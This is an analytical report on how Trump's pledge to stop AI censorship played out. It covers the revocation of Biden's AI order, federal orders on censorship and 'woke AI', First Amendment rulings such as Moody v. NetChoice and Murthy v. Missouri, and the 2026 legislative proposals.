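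Trump also reported the revocation to Congress in a letter he sent to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did so under the two statutes that govern national emergencies, because Biden's AI order had amended an April 2015 order that declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity and blocked the property of people responsible for it. Trump stated that the 2015 emergency remained in effect but gave no reason for revoking the AI order. He correctly attributed the revocation to the rescission order of 20 January, which settles the question of its date.

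### How far censorship explains the revocation

The reasons changed considerably between the rally and the revocation.

| Occasion | Reason for cancelling the order | Place of free speech or censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids rally, December 2023 | None stated directly; the promise followed the accusation about AI and political speech | Central |
| Washington Examiner, December 2023 | Protecting free speech | Central |
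| Republican Party platform, July 2024 | Danger, harm to innovation, "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Free speech named as a basis for future AI; censorship in a separate chapter |
| Rescission order, 20 January 2025 | None specific to AI; DEI, borders and climate for the whole list | Absent |
| Replacement order, 23 January 2025 | Barriers to innovation; ideological bias | Absent |
| White House fact sheet, January 2025 | Burdens on companies, government control | "Free speech" in the closing line |
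| O'Brien and Parvini, January 2025 | Barriers to innovation; ideological bias | Absent |

Trump presented his December 2023 promise to cancel the order as a response to censorship, but censorship had little to do with how he later justified revoking it. The change came six months before he took office, when the Republican platform made innovation the party's first complaint. By January 2025, the case against the order no longer included the accusation about Homeland Security. Free speech remained as a slogan for the policy that would replace the order.

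A supporter of Trump could object that complaints about "ideological bias" are also complaints about censorship. A columnist in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, wanted Trump to ban the equity, climate and "AI safety" goals tied to the Biden order, along with related audits and nonprofits, and argued that this would stop the creation of "new censorship tools". On this view, guidance that builds left-wing assumptions into AI suppresses conservative opinion even if no one deletes a post. O'Brien and Parvini also linked the replacement order to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI".

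Both complaints come from the belief that officials and technology companies are hostile to conservatives. But a chatbot that gives slanted answers does a different kind of harm from a platform that removes a citizen's post, and a rule against one would not prevent the other. In Cedar Rapids, Trump had talked about the government targeting what citizens say, while the replacement order is about what AI systems say. The columnist also thought that revocation alone would achieve little, because it "often does not undo regulations already established". He agreed on this with Kaushik, who wanted to keep much of the order.

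### Whether testing and reporting have returned

TIME noted in 2024 that repealing Biden's order might not immediately affect national security, because most leading AI companies had voluntarily agreed at a summit in Seoul that May to share safety-testing information with governments. Trump's revocation did not affect that agreement. But a government cannot use the agreement to compel a company to hand over test results, as the Biden order allowed.

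Trump showed no sign of returning to compulsory reporting in his first year back in office. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) describes a year of deregulation and efforts to override state AI rules in pursuit of technological dominance. On 23 July 2025, Trump announced the action plan he had ordered, one day after the 180-day deadline.

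An act of Congress would make testing and reporting requirements harder to undo, because a president cannot revoke a law by executive order. Fields-Meyer told TIME in 2024 that federal legislation "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". More than 80 AI bills were before Congress at the time, but TIME thought it unlikely that any would become law soon.

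## What became of the promised ban on AI censorship

Trump had made a more detailed promise in December 2022, a year before Cedar Rapids. In *Free Speech Policy Initiative*, Trump (2022) promised that within hours of his inauguration he would sign an executive order forbidding federal agencies to collude with anyone to suppress, restrict or even categorise Americans' lawful speech. He also promised to stop federal money from paying for labels such as "misinformation" on domestic speech, and to fire officials who had taken part in censorship. Universities that had flagged posts for removal would lose federal research money and student loan support for five years.

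Trump did not mention AI in the plan, but it shows how he thought a ban would work. He would use orders for agencies and legislation for platforms. He wanted Congress to revise Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the sites take down. Only platforms that met standards of neutrality and fairness would keep the protection. He also wanted a "digital Bill of Rights", under which officials would need a court order to take down content and any adult could opt out of content moderation entirely. Because software does so much of the moderating, the opt-out would have freed citizens from AI moderation more directly than any measure he has taken since.

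### The federal censorship order

Trump kept to the timetable, signing the order against federal censorship on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order. *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025) takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register. Trump opens by accusing Biden's administration of suppressing speech it disapproved of, often by putting "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies and other third parties.

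Section 3 prohibits federal departments, agencies, officers, employees and agents from acting, or using federal resources, in a way that conflicts with the policies in section 2. Those policies bar officials from engaging in or facilitating conduct that would "unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen", and bar the use of taxpayer resources to support it. Section 3 does not list private companies or states, though "agent" could cover a contractor doing an agency's work.

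The order does not mention AI, algorithms or any other technique, but an agency that used software to unconstitutionally suppress a citizen's posts would still violate it. Trump therefore did issue a ban on censorship by federal agencies that is broad enough to include censorship by AI.

The word "unconstitutionally" limits that ban considerably, because the order forbids only what the First Amendment already forbids. Officials who believe they may lawfully forward a false post to a platform could keep doing so. In 2022 Trump had promised broader protection for lawful speech, even from collusion that only categorised it. The order does add a presidential instruction and a rule on spending to the existing prohibition.

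Trump's order includes the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government, so anyone who sues has to rely on the First Amendment itself. He left enforcement to his own officials. He told the Attorney General to investigate what the government had done "over the last 4 years" and recommend remedies in a report, but he set no deadline for it and did not require its publication. That period goes back only to Biden's inauguration, so it leaves out the emails that officials at CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, sent to platforms in October 2020, during Trump's first term.

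Agencies' early responses were vague. The National Science Foundation, which had paid for research on moderation software, told RealClearInvestigations that it was reviewing all the executive orders "carefully", and several departments did not answer, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Legal and political experts worried more about the investigation than the ban. According to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end ‘censorship.’ What does that mean?*, they feared that the administration would use the investigation to punish perceived enemies, such as civil servants and researchers who study how propaganda spreads online.

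### Why an order cannot stop a platform from moderating

An executive order binds only the government, so stopping platforms from using AI to moderate content would require an act of Congress, and that law would probably face trouble in court.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), decided seven months after the rally. It arose from laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The Texas law shows what a ban on censorship by platforms might look like. It forbids large platforms to "censor" users' expression because of its viewpoint, and defines the word to include blocking or removing a post, cutting off its advertising money, and making it less visible. Two trade associations challenged the state laws as a whole, and the justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for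 the majority, explained why the Texas law would probably fail as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

Kagan compared these feeds to a newspaper's opinion page. A platform that ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards is compiling other people's speech into its own product, and the First Amendment protects those choices even if the platform excludes very little. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The First Amendment restricts the federal government in the same way, and Trump's complaint about social media is much like Texas's.

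The law on AI moderation is less settled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and also wrote separately. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to delete them, the First Amendment protects that decision even when nobody checks each deletion. She was less sure about a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to decide what counts, because then no human may have chosen which opinions to exclude. A ban aimed only at this kind of moderation would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, but Congress would have to pass it, and Barrett left open whether the First Amendment protects such moderation.

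Three other justices, led by Samuel Alito, thought the majority should not have discussed the feeds. One of them, Clarence Thomas, wanted the lower courts to consider whether platforms resemble common carriers, businesses such as railways that the law can require to serve everyone. That theory would give Congress more room to restrict moderation. The Florida case has not ended. In June 2026 Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reported that the district judge had refused to rule for either side without a trial, but had again treated moderation as protected by the First Amendment.

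### How Missouri v. Biden ended

In *Missouri v. Biden*, two states and several people whose posts platforms had restricted asked a court to order officials to stop pressing companies. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version. In June 2024 the Supreme Court, which heard the case as *Murthy v. Missouri*, reversed the appeals court by six votes to three.

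The majority found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment. The plaintiffs could not trace particular restrictions to particular officials closely enough, or show that they were likely to suffer the same harm again. According to DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, the majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgement. It also thought that many of the district judge's factual findings were "clearly erroneous".

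The case went back to the district court, and after Trump took office the two sides had little left to disagree about. One plaintiff, Jayanta Bhattacharya, withdrew because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, an agency he was suing. According to McFarland's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), the parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and the case ended two days later.

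The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA for ten years from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech, including by changing their algorithms. The three bodies also may not direct or veto a company's moderation decisions. But the decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. Officials can still give companies information and call a post false without attaching a threat. If they break the terms, the judge can do little more than order them to retract a statement.

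The decree does not mention AI. The parties came closest to addressing it when they agreed that "modern technology" does not change the government's duties under the First Amendment. Within DHS, the department Trump had accused, the decree binds only CISA.

Supporters called the settlement proof of a Biden censorship regime, and the New Civil Liberties Alliance, whose lawyers represented two of the plaintiffs, called it a "fatal blow" to the people behind that regime. DiResta objected that no court had found that such a regime existed, and that the Justice Department by then wanted to lose. She has a stake in the argument because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped set up one of the research projects that conservatives accuse of censorship. The decree supports her objection to treating the settlement as proof, because the parties agreed that it is not an admission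 about any allegation in the case.

A settlement from April 2026 is closer to the pledge. The Daily Wire, The Federalist and Texas had sued the State Department for funding and promoting firms that, in separate work, rated the two conservative outlets as unreliable. According to DiResta, the settlement bars the department until 31 January 2036 from using, funding or promoting tools intended to suppress, demonetise or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. That wording would cover AI tools, and it protects Americans in general as well as the plaintiffs. But the settlement binds only the State Department, which can still use such tools against foreign threats and make internal assessments that incidentally touch domestic speech.

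In May 2026 the government settled a similar case, *Berenson v. Biden*. The Justice Department (2026) presented the settlement as a milestone for free speech after a period of censorship that federal and state officials had encouraged.

### Rules on what chatbots produce

Trump issued his first speech rule written specifically for AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Trump cited one model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, and another that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. He argues that a buyer may insist on accuracy, and that Americans who rely on AI for information lose out when developers build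 an ideology into it.

The order directly restrains agencies, and it restrains AI companies only if they want federal contracts. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. The order does not protect citizens' posts, so a company could sell the government a neutral chatbot while its social media software kept deleting what users wrote.

The main objection is that a political condition on chatbots itself puts pressure on speech. A developer that sells one model to everybody has a reason to adjust it for its largest customers, and private users then get the adjusted answers. Trump also named diversity, equity and inclusion as his example of a "dogma", which gives officials a political cue about which bias to look for. Conservatives could have made the same complaint about Biden's order, which asked for safeguards against "misleading"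 and "inflammatory" output from AI used in government.

Trump softened the condition by telling the Office of Management and Budget to give companies latitude in how they comply. He also told it to let them meet the openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). A company can therefore build in some political judgements if users can readily see them. But vendors still have a strong reason to be cautious, because one that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to shut the system down.

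### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He wanted Congress to replace them with one national standard that would, among other things, ensure that "censorship is prevented". The order itself does not ban censorship, and Trump did not define the term or say who should be stopped from censoring.

The order's immediate targets are state AI laws. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. States with laws the department judged onerous could lose some federal broadband money. Trump's example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on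 protected groups.

A state that dictates a model's answers may be controlling expression, so the free-speech argument has real merit. But it fits poorly with a ban on moderation by private companies. If the First Amendment protects a developer's choice about what its chatbot produces, it is hard to see why it would not protect a platform's choice about which posts its software removes. Kagan's reasoning in *Moody* favours the companies in both situations.

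### Proposals to Congress in 2026

The order led to the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress released on 20 March. One of its seven parts covers censorship and opens with the official statement closest to Trump's Cedar Rapids pledge, that the federal government must prevent the use of AI systems to "silence or censor lawful political expression or dissent".

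The next two requests are narrower. Under the first, Congress would stop the federal government from coercing technology companies, including AI providers, to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. Under the second, it would give Americans an effective way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides. Both apply only to the government, so neither would stop a company from using AI to take down a post.

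This result is odd. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) describes the provision as a response to conservatives' complaints that technology companies are biased against them, which the companies deny. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, nevertheless told Fox News that the framework would protect "our First Amendment rights from AI censorship". That is true of censorship by officials, where the right to redress would fill the largest gap in the federal censorship order.

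Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the section as protection for both developers and users. But *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the section "rather ironic" because the administration was asking Congress to forbid something it had just done. According to the article, the administration had recently tried to compel certain outputs from the AI company Anthropic and had designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

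A writer at Reason had also warned that officials could easily use the Take It Down Act to press platforms into doing what an administration wants. Trump signed the act in 2025, and the framework asks Congress to build on it. It outlaws publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would do much of what the framework requested. According to McKinney's *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (2026), people could sue federal officials who coerce, or try to coerce, broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into acting against lawful speech. The bill would also make the government's communications with these companies about users' speech more transparent. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) reported that the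 senators were responding to pressure from both administrations. Their examples were the removal of posts about Covid-19 under Biden and the controversy over the television host Jimmy Kimmel under Trump. Like the framework, the bill would leave companies free to moderate with AI on their own initiative.

### Screening foreign students' posts

Trump's government has since used AI to look for political speech. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department would cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials defended the method as a matter of national security and argued that ignoring public information about visa applicants would be negligent.

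In *AAUP v. Rubio*, academic associations sued over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. After a trial, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment, which he held protects noncitizens lawfully in the country as fully as it protects citizens. His ruling covered the arrests and threats of deportation but did not decide whether the department may use AI to read posts. Three labour unions challenged the monitoring in a separate lawsuit the following month.

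The programme does not break the pledge as Trump worded it. He promised to stop AI from censoring American citizens, and the State Department is searching what foreigners post and punishing some of them by revoking their visas. The programme does resemble what he accused Biden's DHS of doing, which was using AI to target people for political speech, though its targets are not citizens. A review of a student's account could also include replies from American classmates. But no public record appears to show Trump's administration using AI to remove or restrict a citizen's post.
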